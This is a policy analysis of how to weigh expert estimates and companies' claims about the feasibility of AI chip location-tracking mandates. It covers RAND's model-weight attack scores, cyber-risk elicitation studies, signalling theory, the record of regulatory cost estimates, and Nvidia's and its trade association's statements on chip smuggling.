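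The models' ranges from the 5% to the 95% value contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' middle values were closer to the true cost for five of the six technologies. Both approaches were too pessimistic, with middle values above the true cost in five of six cases. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* cautions that results for six related technologies over at most ten years don't prove that models are better in general.

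An entire profession's forecasts can be far off. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that experts surveyed in 2020 expected future wind power costs to be 50% lower than experts had predicted five years earlier.

Nobody has a history of costs for mandatory location checks, so a study of chip tracking can't rely on a model alone. But analysts can ask experts about the parts they judge well and take the rest from data. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much customising it needs. Researchers then look up how fast costs fell for past technologies with similar ratings. When they tested this on solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%. For firmware, engineers could list the components that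 must change and the server models that need testing, and the analyst could then look up how long chip makers took to complete past updates of similar size.

### RAND's attack scores

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) contains the best-known set of elicited estimates in AI security. It covers 38 ways to steal a model, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover of the building. RAND scored the feasibility of each from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for five levels of attacker, giving 190 scores in total. The levels range from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5).

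Experts in AI and security first suggested scores to RAND's researchers. The researchers then showed experts a tentative set, asked for corrections and held workshops where experts could debate the scores in person. Each final score is a rough, rounded average of opinion. RAND calls it a conceptual "center of mass" because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers.

RAND's process resembled Delphi in its repeated feedback but was less strict. Experts who saw the tentative scores may have stayed close to them. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. A score that nobody challenged might therefore have had wide support, or few experts might have considered it.

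Each score is a rough guide to the chance that a single operation would be willing and able to carry out the attack against an average technology company with only basic security. The attack need not obtain the model, only bring the attacker closer to it. The score also describes the most capable attacker at that level. A high score for OC5 therefore doesn't mean that a state would probably succeed in stealing a model from a well-defended laboratory. Even an attack with a low score might succeed if it is tried many times.

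Rounding matters because RAND used the scores to help decide which defences a company needs. It counted an attack as feasible if its rounded score was above 1, and placed the matching defence at the lowest security level where the attack was feasible. Suppose ten experts rate an attack by OC3, the middle level of attacker. If six say 1 and four say 2, the average of 1.4 rounds down to 1 and the attack counts as infeasible. If one expert changes from 1 to 2, the average of 1.5 rounds up to 2, and companies facing OC3 attackers need a new defence. RAND also consulted experts on the security levels themselves, which would have caught some such oddities.

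RAND looked for real cases of every attack and threw out any expert's score that these cases showed was too low, such as a claim that criminals couldn't do something they had already done. The check could not catch scores that were too high, because no public record can show that a state is unable to do something. RAND's account of its method mentions no seed questions and no comparison of the scores with later outcomes.

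The scores are also weakest for the attackers most relevant to state theft, because RAND found much less agreement about the two highest levels, OC4 and OC5, than about OC1 to OC3. Opinions differed little on ordinary hacking but a great deal on physical break-ins, supply chains and human spies. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for the three lower levels and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5. The case for extra defences against those eight therefore depends on the judgements that experts agreed on least.

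Researchers could test some of the lower scores by hiring security testers, giving them the budget of an OC2 or OC3 operation, and having them attack ordinary companies. Nobody can hire an OC5 attacker, so the OC5 scores will probably remain opinion. They are still useful as a checklist and as a summary of what informed people believed in 2024.

### Formal elicitation of AI cyber risk

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, has used the IDEA protocol to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to create working malware for an attack on a large American company. The researchers told the experts that the chance was 25% without AI. They then described five increasingly difficult hacking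 puzzles and asked how the chance would change if the group's AI model could solve each one.

The experts put it at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. The second range is wide largely because the experts worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. One group thought such a model would make up for criminals' limited skills, while the other thought real attacks were much messier than puzzles. The organisers had spread people from the same organisation across both groups, so the discussions may have contributed as much to the split as the experts' backgrounds did.

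Discussion also seems to have corrected mistakes. On the easiest puzzle, one expert's estimate fell from 75% to 30% between rounds, while nobody else's moved by more than seven points. The researchers still had to exclude two of the seven people who answered every question, because those two had misunderstood what they were being asked.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues' *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the larger study that followed, borrowed RAND's five levels of attacker. Nine of the 43 security experts invited estimated how AI would affect the risk of a third-level (OC3) group attacking small firms with ransomware. They estimated the risk in parts: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the damage. Each expert had to provide 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, and revise them after an online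 workshop.

These estimates are much narrower in scope than RAND's scores, but they let readers see how unsure each expert was and which part of the risk caused the disagreement. Estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than estimates of probabilities.

The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average, as they arguably should. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This tests consistency, not accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for attackers without AI, which suggests that they had overlooked the starting value.

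Making 50 estimates took each expert so much time that the researchers tried replacing people with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different security experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. When the researchers multiplied the estimates together, the added risk based on the human experts' estimates could be more than ten times the model's, and nobody knows which was closer to the truth.

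Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and present them as a way to find where experts disagree. A similar study could learn more about the experts' accuracy by adding ten seed questions to the 50 estimates, such as asking them to predict the results of security tests due to finish before the second round.

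## Weighing a statement from an interested company

A company's claim that it can't build something is evidence only to the extent that the company would be less likely to make the claim if it could build it. If a chip maker would call location checks infeasible no matter what its engineers had found, a legislator learns nothing from the claim, even if the engineers know the answer.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. A ratio of 4 multiplies the odds that the claim is true by four, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

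### A worked example

In this invented example, an analyst has read the public documents and thinks there is a 60% chance that a chip maker could add a location check to its existing chips within a year. The company opposes a mandate. The analyst judges that it would call the check infeasible 95% of the time if the check were infeasible, and 80% of the time if it were feasible. In the remaining cases, the company would say the check is feasible.

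In 1,000 such cases, the check would be feasible in 600, and the company would deny this in 480 of them. The check would be infeasible in the other 400, and the company would say so in 380. The company would therefore say the check is infeasible in 860 cases, and it would be feasible in 480 of those, or 56%. This is only four percentage points lower than the 60% chance before the denial.

An admission counts for much more than a denial. The company would admit feasibility in 120 of the 600 feasible cases. It would also do so in 20 of the 400 infeasible ones, through a press officer's mistake or a wish to please a customer. The estimate after an admission is therefore 120/140, or 86%. The initial 60% estimate is equivalent to odds of 1.5 to 1. An admission has a likelihood ratio of 20%/5% = 4, which raises the odds to 6 to 1. A denial has a ratio of 80%/95% = 0.84, which lowers them to 1.26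 to 1.

An admission is a statement against interest, meaning that it harms the party making it. Gioino (2026) reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Nvidia's chief executive conceded, after 11 hours of questioning in Congress, that some of the company's chips had reached China. He had no obvious reason to say so if it were untrue.

Suppose the analyst hears of the admission only from somebody who was in the room, and this person has a 10% chance of getting the company's answer wrong, whichever answer it gave. In the feasible cases, the analyst would hear of 108 real admissions and 48 denials misreported as admissions. In the infeasible cases, the figures would be 18 and 38. The estimated chance of feasibility is now 156/212, or 74%. About 41% of the reported admissions would have been denials.

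The error may not be equally likely in both directions. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays a second-hand admission, and the man who reported it sponsors the bill. If a listener hoping for an admission mistook 20% of denials for admissions and never missed a real one, the estimate would be 69%.

### When talk is free

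Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a well-informed sender who advises a receiver with somewhat different aims. They found that the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose that between 0 and 24 of every 1,000 legally held chips miss a location check on an ordinary day, with every number in that range equally likely, and that only the company knows the true number. BIS wants to allow exactly that many misses before it investigates. The company wants BIS to allow three more, but not many more, because Congress might pass a stricter rule if this one were too loose for BIS to catch anyone. If BIS believed exact figures, a company with 10 misses would report 13, so BIS would soon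 stop believing them.

BIS can, however, believe the company's answer if the company only has to choose between two ranges. If the company says "under six", BIS allows three misses, the middle of that range. If the company says "six or more", BIS allows 15. A company with exactly six misses wants BIS to allow nine, which is equally far from three and 15. A company with fewer than six does better with three, and one with more does better with 15, so both tell the truth. If the company wanted six extra misses instead of three, BIS would learn nothing even from this choice.

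The result depends on the two sides sharing some interests. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on cheap talk, a sender and receiver who want the same thing can communicate fully, while talk between direct opponents conveys no information. A chip maker that wants no mandate is close to an opponent when Congress asks about deadlines, because it gains by naming whichever figure would defeat the bill. It may be much more reliable about which updates would break customers' machines, since neither side wants that.

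Chip makers also differ from the model's sender in ways that can make their statements better or worse evidence. The sender knows the truth, but a company that has never assigned an engineer to the problem may not. The model also has only one listener, while a chip maker speaks to Congress, investors and foreign customers at once, and may deny that it can track chips mainly to reassure the customers. A false statement that has no consequences in Washington could still lose the company business if an important customer found out.

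### When silence is informative

A company's silence about a fact it could easily prove can reveal more than its statements. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) developed the theory. Milgrom's main example is a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything. Milgrom suggests that a regulated firm facing a regulator is in a similar position.

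For example, suppose an outside laboratory grades each chip's key protection from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong), all grades are equally common, and companies choose whether to publish their grades. Companies with a 5 publish. Buyers then expect a silent company to have an average grade of 2.5, so companies with a 4 gain by publishing too. That lowers the average for silent companies to 2, so companies with a 3 also gain by publishing, and so on until only companies with a 1 stay silent.

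The argument also applies to a mandate. A chip maker that opposes a mandate and could prove its chips can't sign a landmark's challenge would have a strong reason to publish the proof. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that the chips can sign.

Milgrom assumes that the salesman can't misreport, that communication has no downside, and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. All three assumptions are doubtful for chip makers. A misleading answer in a private briefing may never be discovered. Publishing a proof about key storage might help thieves and rivals, so even a company with a good case might not do it. Outsiders may not know that a company has run a relevant test, in which case they can't tell that it is withholding the result.

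Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the weakest of those presented. Similarly, if a company makes four objections to a mandate in an hour's briefing and the fourth is weak, the analyst should doubt that it has a strong fifth.

Most people are less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which people disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders withheld unless they got repeated feedback, and a legislator who votes on one chip bill gets very little.

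### When a denial deserves weight

The table changes the invented inputs of the worked example. Each row starts from 60%.

| What the analyst hears | Chance if the check is infeasible | Chance if it is feasible | New estimate that it is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare denial | 95% | 80% | 56% |
| A denial that would cost the company dearly if false | 95% | 30% | 32% |
| A denial with a specific reason that outsiders can check | 60% | 10% | 20% |
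| A denial from a start-up that sells location checks | 40% | 5% | 16% |

A company might give a specific reason, such as that Hopper's identity key can sign only one fixed kind of message. It would hesitate to invent this, because a laboratory with a rented H100 might show that it was false.

When a company could give a specific reason for its denial, not giving one is also evidence. In the table, the company gives a specific reason in 60% of infeasible cases and 10% of feasible ones, and a vague denial in 35% and 70%. A vague denial therefore raises the estimate of feasibility from 60% to 75%. If secrecy allowed the company to give its reason in only 20% of infeasible cases and 5% of feasible ones, vague denials would occur in 75% of both, and the estimate would stay at 60%. An analyst should therefore offer to hear the reason under a confidentiality agreement before treating a vague answer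 as evidence.

A testable prediction is useful because it can turn out wrong. Suppose that, after a bare denial, the company predicts that an H100's signing time will vary by at least 10 ms, too much for a useful distance limit. Suppose also that this prediction would be true in 90% of infeasible cases and 20% of feasible ones. The estimated probability of feasibility then falls from 56% to 22% if a laboratory confirms the prediction, and rises to 91% if the laboratory refutes it.

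A company can also face consequences for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and provable disclosure as extremes of a continuum. Most company statements fall between them, with sworn or audited ones nearer the provable end. In the table, consequences for lying reduce false denials from 80% to 30% of feasible cases, so the company would admit feasibility in the other 70%. An admission would also be more convincing, with the estimated probability of feasibility after one rising from 86% to 95%.

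Agreement from a rival is strong evidence if the rival would profit from the opposite answer. If a start-up that sells location checks agreed with the chip maker's denial, the estimate would fall from 56% to 14%. A second chip maker's denial, with the same inputs as the first, would reduce it only to 52%. If both chip makers signed the same trade association letter, the analyst should count it as one denial.

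Congress needs to do more than hear both sides. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when competition between advisers brings out the truth. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise one of Milgrom and Roberts's results as saying that all the information will be revealed if, whatever the truth is, somebody wants it known. Chip tracking seems to meet that condition, since start-ups gain if it is feasible and chip makers gain if it isn't. However, the result applies to facts the advisers can prove, and a start-up can't prove much about Nvidia's firmware. Vaccari (2023) considers two equally well-informed advisers with conflicting interests, and notes that a decision maker can rely on them when misreporting is burdensome enough to deter it. Neither condition holds for chip tracking. Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition is not generally enough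 when the decision maker is poorly informed or naive.

### What became of earlier claims

The result of the worked example depends most on how often the company would deny something it could do. For a single bare denial to reduce the estimate from 60% to 25%, that rate would have to be about 21%, not 80%. Researchers have compared the predicted costs of past regulations with what firms later paid, which gives some idea of what rate is realistic.

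*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) examined 28 rules, mostly from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The predicted total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. But for EPA and OSHA rules, predictions of the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a tonne of pollution, were too low about as often as they were too high. Many totals were wrong because the rules had less effect than planned, sometimes because firms didn't fully comply.

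Those predictions came from regulators, who had often relied on industry data. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) reviewed ten surveys, some of which covered industry's own predictions. In one, by the economist Hart Hodges, industry's figures were too high for all 12 rules and more than double the later cost for 11. In another, industry overestimated the capital costs of four of five rules, and the EPA overestimated three. The US budget office's survey of regulators' estimates found a more even split. Of 40 comparable rules, 16 cost less than predicted, 12 cost more and 12 were about right.

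Hodges's figures call for some caution. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) point out in an earlier version of their paper that some of the comparisons in a related article by Hodges and a colleague used later forecasts instead of actual costs.

Industry's errors may have been honest. Before a 1990 law limited sulphur dioxide from power stations, industry estimated costs as high as $1,500 a ton. By the late 1990s a permit to emit a ton cost about $150, partly because railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport. In 1986 nobody had a commercial process for making HFC-134a, a substitute for an ozone-destroying refrigerant, yet most new American cars used it in their air conditioners from 1991. An engineer who called the switch infeasible in 1986 could have been accurately describing the technology available then.

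Firms may also not have looked for cheaper ways to comply. According to Harrington and colleagues, a company may not pay engineers to find the best way to comply with a proposal that might never become law, so its analyst quotes the price of an off-the-shelf option. A chip maker could likewise honestly call a location check impractical because it has not looked for a better method.

#### Costs that were too low

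Some rules cost more than regulators expected. When the EPA banned the pesticide aldicarb, it correctly predicted which substitutes farmers would use but greatly overestimated how well they would work. The agency later allowed aldicarb again in some places. OSHA expected its rule on powered platforms to save money, but a slump in construction reduced the savings. A rule requiring an extra brake light on cars cost about twice the forecast.

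The EPA's vehicle emissions inspection programme is a closer parallel to chip tracking because it depended on checking equipment already in use. Repairs cut pollution far less than the agency had predicted, so each unit of reduction cost more. The programme also ran well behind schedule, and the unit cost stayed above the forecast despite the extra time.

#### Which claims researchers can check

Nobody can check a cost estimate for a rule that never took effect. Suppose industry calls 100 proposed rules unaffordable and is right about 40. Regulators drop 30 of those 40 and 10 of the other 60. Researchers can examine only the 60 rules that remain, and will find that industry was wrong about 50 of them, or 83%, although it was wrong about only 60% of the original 100.

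By protesting, companies can also change the outcome they predict. One study that Harrington and colleagues cite found that regulators had made cost-saving changes during drafting to all 12 rules it examined. If a company objects to a strict draft and then complies cheaply with the milder final rule, its objection to the draft may still have been correct. Delay can also make a correct objection look wrong. During the two years the EPA spent developing its rule on ozone-destroying chemicals, industry worked hard to find alternatives. A chip maker that called 180 days infeasible in 2025 could likewise have been right, even if it met the same requirement easily in 2027.

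The choice of rules also affects the result. Eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 version used tradable permits, fees or similar incentives, although such rules were a tiny share of all regulation. Regulators had overestimated the cost of seven of the eight. Economists like to study incentive-based rules, and the flexibility of these rules gives firms more ways to save money.

Even an unbiased forecaster can be too high most of the time. If nine rules cost $50 million each and a tenth costs $550 million, the average is $100 million. A forecaster who predicts $100 million for every rule will be right on average but too high nine times out of ten. Simpson makes this argument about regulators, and in a test on 18 rules he could not rule out that their estimates were unbiased. The estimates were still very inaccurate, ranging from a fifth of the later cost to 11 times as much.

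Skewed costs are a less convincing explanation for industry's overestimates. In Simpson's illustrations, about 59% of unbiased estimates would be too high. Hodges found overestimates for all 12 rules. At Simpson's rate, the chance of that would be about 0.2% if the rules were independent.

An analyst can reasonably conclude that industry's cost figures tend to be high, and treat a chip maker's figure as nearer the top of the likely range than the middle. The record doesn't justify halving every figure. It also provides little evidence about mechanisms that somebody is trying to defeat. Nobody is trying to defeat a power station's cheaper method of cleaning its smoke, but a cheaper location check may also be easier to fake.

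### The case for deferring to insiders

Company engineers know about integration and support problems that outsiders may never have met. A researcher who gets one H100 to answer a landmark has shown that the chip can do it, but the manufacturer has to make the feature work on every server model that contains the chip, alongside the firmware that controls power and memory, and keep it working through years of updates. It must also help customers whose machines stop responding and make sure the feature doesn't give attackers a way in.

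Some of these problems appear only at scale. Suppose a firmware update permanently disables one chip in 10,000. A trial on 100 chips would have a 1% chance of revealing the fault, but an update to a million chips would destroy about 100 of them. To be 95% sure that the rate is below one in 10,000, the manufacturer would need to update about 30,000 chips without a failure. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund complains of a "Catch-22" because trade associations want location checks validated at global scale before a law requires anyone to deploy them. Both this complaint and the worry about faults that small trials miss are fair, and a law could address them by requiring a gradual rollout that pauses if too many chips fail.

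Outsiders have also been wrong about what technology would achieve. When OSHA limited workers' exposure to lead in 1978, it expected smelters to adopt new processes. The only American smelter to use one of them went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and another process was still "on the horizon" years later. Firms gave workers respirators instead. The rule nominally cost less than predicted, but lead levels still exceeded the limit as late as 1994. A tracking mandate could fail in the same way if companies installed software that satisfied the law but didn't catch smugglers.

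Recent evidence also suggests that regulators struggle to predict what firms will do. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) covers 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, the way firms complied differed substantially from what the agency had expected.

These are good reasons to trust insiders about which tasks a project involves, but weaker reasons to accept a company's conclusion that the project is infeasible. Engineers at other firms can check a list of steps, but nobody can check an unexplained conclusion in that way. A company that calls a project infeasible but won't list even the general steps hasn't shared the knowledge that makes insiders worth deferring to.

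### Think tanks, legislators and vendors

Claims by supporters of chip tracking should be tested in the same way as claims by its opponents, by asking whether the speaker would have said the same thing anyway. Bill Foster, the Illinois congressman behind the bill, told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips. As a former physicist who has designed computer chips, he is better placed to judge than most legislators, but he was unlikely to call his own bill unworkable. Reuters also found independent technical experts who agreed with him, and their view is stronger evidence because they had less to gain.

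Advocates tend to quote companies selectively. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites Nvidia's statement that location software is "technically feasible to develop" and adds, "We'll take their word for it." But it doesn't accept the trade associations' claim that the technology is untested. There is some logic in this, because an admission deserves more weight than a denial. However, Nvidia admitted only that the software is feasible to develop, and such software can still be easy to fool.

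A think tank that has endorsed a policy has a reputation to protect. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) calls the Chip Security Act a practical solution. He also mentions demonstrations on H100s, which may be the same ones other supporters cite. The word "practical" is weak evidence, because a commentary in favour of the bill would probably have used it whether or not it was true. CSET's finding that location checks have neglected shortcomings is more informative, because the same study found the checks feasible and useful. Readers can also check whether an organisation has ever reported that a measure it wanted wouldn't work.

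Vendors of location checks have the opposite bias to chip makers. Suppose a start-up would call its product feasible 98% of the time if it were feasible and 85% of the time if it weren't. Its claim would raise a 60% estimate of feasibility to only 63%, about as small a change as the chip maker's denial produced.

The record of public projects is a reason for caution about such claims. According to Harrington and colleagues, government projects, unlike regulations, usually cost more than forecast. Robert Moses, who built much of modern New York's infrastructure, routinely understated costs to win quick approval, then raised the figures several-fold once construction was under way. Even if ten vendors each make an unbiased estimate, a government that picks the cheapest will probably choose one that has underestimated the work.

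A government buyer can make a vendor's claim more informative by requiring the vendor to pay if the claim proves false. For example, the contract could require a refund if more than one correctly placed chip in 1,000 fails the check on an average day in the first year. If the vendor refuses, the buyer should ask what failure rate it would guarantee.

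## What Nvidia and its trade association have said about chip tracking

On 17 May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg News in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Diversion means sending chips on to a place where export rules forbid them, in this case China. As Droulers reported in *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (2025), Huang argued that a Grace Blackwell system, Nvidia's latest product, weighs nearly two tons, so nobody could hide one in a backpack. He also said that buyers monitor themselves carefully because they want to keep buying from Nvidia.

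Huang had a lot to lose if people did not believe him. China had provided $17 billion of Nvidia's revenue, or 13% of the total, in the company's last financial year, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Two days before the interview, eight members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in the House, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

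His reasons were weak. The weight of a Grace Blackwell system doesn't stop anyone from smuggling older chips such as the H100. Vendors at a market in Shenzhen were selling those openly, according to a New York Times report that Transformer cites. Buyers who plan to smuggle won't report themselves. Some evidence was also public by then, as prosecutors in Singapore had charged three people with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.

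Huang was talking about whether smuggling happens, not whether tracking would work. Reuters reported on 5 May 2025 that Nvidia had publicly claimed it could not track its products after sale. Reuters paraphrased the claim, so it is unclear whether Nvidia meant that it had no such system or that nobody could build one. The same article cited two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations, who said that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips. But Google tracks chips in its own data centres, where it isn't trying to catch a dishonest customer.

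### The industry letter and the August post

On 21 July 2025, seven trade associations, including Nvidia's trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), wrote to the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to oppose the bill. They asked for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" (quoted in Transformer).

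The associations objected that nobody had tested location checks at global scale, for reliability, or against people trying to cheat, though they did not say the checks were infeasible. They added that the bill would involve tens of millions of chips and servers, and that banned users could rent computing remotely or travel abroad to use it. These were reasonable points in July 2025. But the associations also called technology mandates a tool of last resort, so a favourable review might not have won their support.

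One objection was that many data centres have little or no internet connection. The CAIS Action Fund replied that the bill let such sites use on-site audits or certificates from an American company instead. That would allow them to comply, but the dummy servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme were meant to fool this kind of inspection.

Three days after the letter, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had entered China illegally. Nvidia told CNBC that building data centres from smuggled products was a "losing proposition", technically and economically, because data centres need service and support (Newsio's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a ‘losing proposition’* (2025)). Nvidia didn't dispute the $1 billion figure in that statement.

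By August, China's internet regulator had recently summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips, and the US Congress was considering a law to require chip tracking. Nvidia replied to both with one blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in English and Chinese. It wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A kill switch would let somebody disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor would give them hidden access. As a cautionary example, Nvidia cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

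Nvidia's post never mentions location verification, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* presented it as a call for American policymakers to drop hardware-level tracking as well. In the post, Nvidia objects to controls built into the hardware but accepts "optional software features, controlled by the user". Software that answered timed challenges would fit that description if the chip's owner chose to install it.

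According to the CAIS Action Fund, the bill's text also rules out any requirement for a kill switch, so Nvidia was criticizing something the bill didn't require. But the worry had a basis, because Representative Bill Foster had told Reuters before introducing the bill that he also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

Nvidia issued another narrowly worded denial that year. After Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden trackers in some server shipments, a spokesperson said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products" (OODA Loop's *Nvidia*). The statement doesn't cover devices that others install or tracking software that customers know about.

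### Fleet Intelligence

On 20 November 2025, Huang again told Bloomberg that chips were not being diverted. The same day, the Justice Department announced arrests for exporting AI technology to China. Both events appear in the footnotes of a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published.

Three weeks later, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built, and privately demonstrated, software that could indicate which country a chip was in. In the Reuters story, carried by The Standard, an unnamed Nvidia official said the software used the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers and would locate a chip about as well as other internet services can. In its official statement in the same story, Nvidia mentioned only the "health and inventory" of customers' chips. In a blog post that month, Nvidia said the service was opt-in and installed by customers, and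 that its chips had no "hardware tracking technology".

Nvidia had a commercial reason to avoid the word "location". That week President Trump had said he would allow sales of the H200 to China, where the authorities were already suspicious of American chips. Nvidia was also still dismissing some smuggling reports, calling those about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek "far-fetched", though it promised to investigate any credible tip (TechRepublic's *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*).

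The December software is the best evidence in the dispute that Nvidia can estimate where a willing customer's chip is, but it is poor evidence that the company could locate smuggled chips, because smugglers could decline to install it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* called the feature a possible deterrent but noted the same limitation.

Nvidia made the service, named Fleet Intelligence, generally available for free in May 2026 (Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026)), about five months after announcing it. Nvidia had been demonstrating a working version for some time before that. A company that took five months to release a service it could already demonstrate would have little time to spare under a 180-day deadline. But Nvidia was working to its own schedule and might have moved faster if a law had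 required it.

### The trade association's description

In March 2026, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee prepared to consider the Chip Security Act, the SIA opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The SIA's members would have to comply with those mandates.

"Potentially infeasible" commits the SIA to very little, since almost any untested requirement could turn out to be infeasible. The phrase also doesn't identify which requirement the SIA meant, and the bill's wording had been changing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required chips to be "outfitted with" mechanisms for location verification, using techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" when the law was enacted. A later draft on the House Rules Committee's website required only that chips be "secured by" such mechanisms, which seems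 to leave more room for software. The drafters also gave licence holders a year, instead of 180 days, before they had to start reporting suspected diversion.

By March 2026, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade body, was complaining that the latest version of the bill also raised the possibility of "workload verification", or checking what computations a chip runs (DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*). That is much harder and more intrusive than checking which country a chip is in. If the SIA was thinking of workload checks, a study can learn almost nothing about pings from its doubts.

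Flynn accepted that companies had "valid commercial reasons" to verify location, but thought a government mandate would make foreign buyers distrust American technology and let Chinese firms advertise theirs as free of tracking. He wanted Congress to give BIS more staff and money instead. His objection would stand even if location checks worked perfectly, so it belongs in a study's discussion of costs.

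### Foster's account

Foster described Nvidia's private position to MIT Technology Review, which published his account on 12 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026), a detailed summary of the article, he said that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". He also said, "They never put anything in writing." Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to comment or to confirm his account.

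Foster co-sponsors the bill and plans a stricter one that would prevent an advanced chip from connecting until somebody had verified its operating licence, so he would benefit if people believed that Nvidia found tracking easy. But he has experience designing chips and is unlikely to have misunderstood a technical answer. Nobody has said whether the representatives were engineers or lobbyists, or when the conversations took place. Newsroom America reports the same quotation, but it is also summarising the magazine, so the two summaries count as one source.

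Even if Foster remembered the words perfectly, "this" could mean several things. The bill as drafted would accept facility inspections, company attestations (formal statements by a company) or ping-based signals. Nvidia could truthfully say it could comply if it had only inspections in mind. Foster's reference to technical safeguards makes pings more likely, but he didn't specify a chip generation, deadline or type of attacker. He also said he hadn't asked why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. The answer might have shown whether the obstacle was cost, customers' objections or a technical problem.

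MIT Technology Review judged that the private remark went further than anything Nvidia had said publicly, but this may overstate how new it was. According to the CAIS Action Fund, Nvidia had already called location software feasible, and it had been offering such software to customers since May. Foster's account added the suggestion that Nvidia could meet the bill's requirements.

### From "no evidence" to "I do believe"

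Nvidia's public position on smuggling had softened slightly before Foster spoke. In October 2026, MIT Technology Review asked whether Fleet Intelligence could be used to prevent smuggling. Nvidia didn't answer directly, but sent a statement saying that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion", which it called "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had. "Insignificant" is a weaker claim than "no evidence", so a study should treat them as different positions.

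Nvidia announced a larger change on 30 November, the day before a House committee was due to question Huang, who had been back in his job for about a week after resigning earlier that month (Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*). "Neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning specialist companies that rent out AI chips, would have to use Fleet Intelligence. According to Stanciuc, the software by then covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and its records fed into BIS audits. Nvidia also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

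The software is more useful against smugglers when it is compulsory. While it was optional, a chip that never reported its location wasn't suspicious, because its owner might simply not have installed the software. If a neocloud must install it on every chip, Nvidia has a reason to ask about any chip that doesn't report. But the rule doesn't cover chips held by other kinds of customer. The July 2025 letter referred to tens of millions of chips and servers worldwide, and 100,000 is at most 1% of that.

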